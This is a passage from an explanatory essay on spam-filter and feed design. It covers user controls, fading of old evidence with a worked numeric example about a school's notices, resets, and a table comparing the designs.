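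Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *PILOT*, reached a similar conclusion about social media feeds. Ten people compared three sets of controls, and more controls did not necessarily feel like more work. Their experience depended more on whether they could check what the controls had done and repair it. To check a mail filter, the user has to see what it blocked, so letting her correct the filter's reasons is of little use unless the program also shows her the blocked mail, for instance in a digest.

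### Fading old evidence and starting again

Some errors persist because the filter never forgets. A designer can let old evidence fade, so that a sender's suspicion gradually returns to its starting value unless new evidence arrives. Suppose the filter begins with a 20% suspicion of the school and multiplies the odds by 1.5 after each deletion. In logarithms, each deletion adds 0.405, and the filter blocks the school once the total exceeds 3.58, which happens after nine deletions. If the filter drops a share f of the total each week, the total from weekly deletions can never exceed

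0.405/f

With f at 10%, this limit is 4.05, and the filter blocks the school after 21 deletions. No deletion arrives the following week, so the evidence fades and the next notice gets through. In the long run, Ana would lose about one notice in seven, whereas a filter without fading would block them all. With f at 20%, the limit is 2.03 and the filter never blocks the school.

The filter would also never block an unwanted sender who wrote once a week, given the same starting suspicion. A shop that wrote every day would still be blocked after 11 deletions, because the evidence against it would build up faster than it faded. Fading therefore protects infrequent senders, whether or not the user wants their mail. It also erases corrections. At 10% a week, a "not spam" mark loses half its effect in about seven weeks and almost all of it within a year, while the user keeps making misleading deletions.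 Deliberate marks should fade much more slowly than evidence from habits, or not at all.

A reset removes everything the system has learned about a user. *AutoLike* (2025), another audit of TikTok, cites the company's announcement of a way to refresh its main feed. A reset can help someone whose feed or filter has gone wrong in ways she can't identify, and it takes one decision. But it also removes what the system had learned correctly, and it doesn't fix the cause of the error. If Ana reset her filter and continued to delete the school's notices, they would disappear again after nine weeks. She would lose less by resetting the filter only for the school, as long as the program then recorded that she wanted the school's mail.

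### The designs compared

Since these designs counter different mechanisms, a provider would probably have to combine several of them.

| Design | Mechanism it counters | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A shared filter with no personal learning | Misreading one person's habits | Gray mail, and errors in the shared labels |
| A personal threshold | Differences in how strict users are | Differences between one sender and another |
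| Learning only from mail the user could see | Counting absence as a lack of interest | No evidence about mail she never sees |
| Greater weight for deliberate marks | Many weak signals outweighing a clear one | Marks are rare and mostly concern mistakes she noticed |
| Separate buttons | One action with several meanings | Careless presses, which do more harm than before |
| Active learning | Too few labels, and doubtful verdicts | Confident mistakes |
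| Random polling | One-sided feedback, and silence counted as agreement | Slow to reach any one sender in a personal mailbox |
| Correctable reasons | Wrong conclusions from one message about others | Takes care and skill, and the user must see the verdict |
| Fading | Old evidence that no longer applies, and permanent blocks | Continued misreading, and corrections that fade too |
| A reset | Accumulated errors of any kind | The cause of the errors, and the loss of correct learning |
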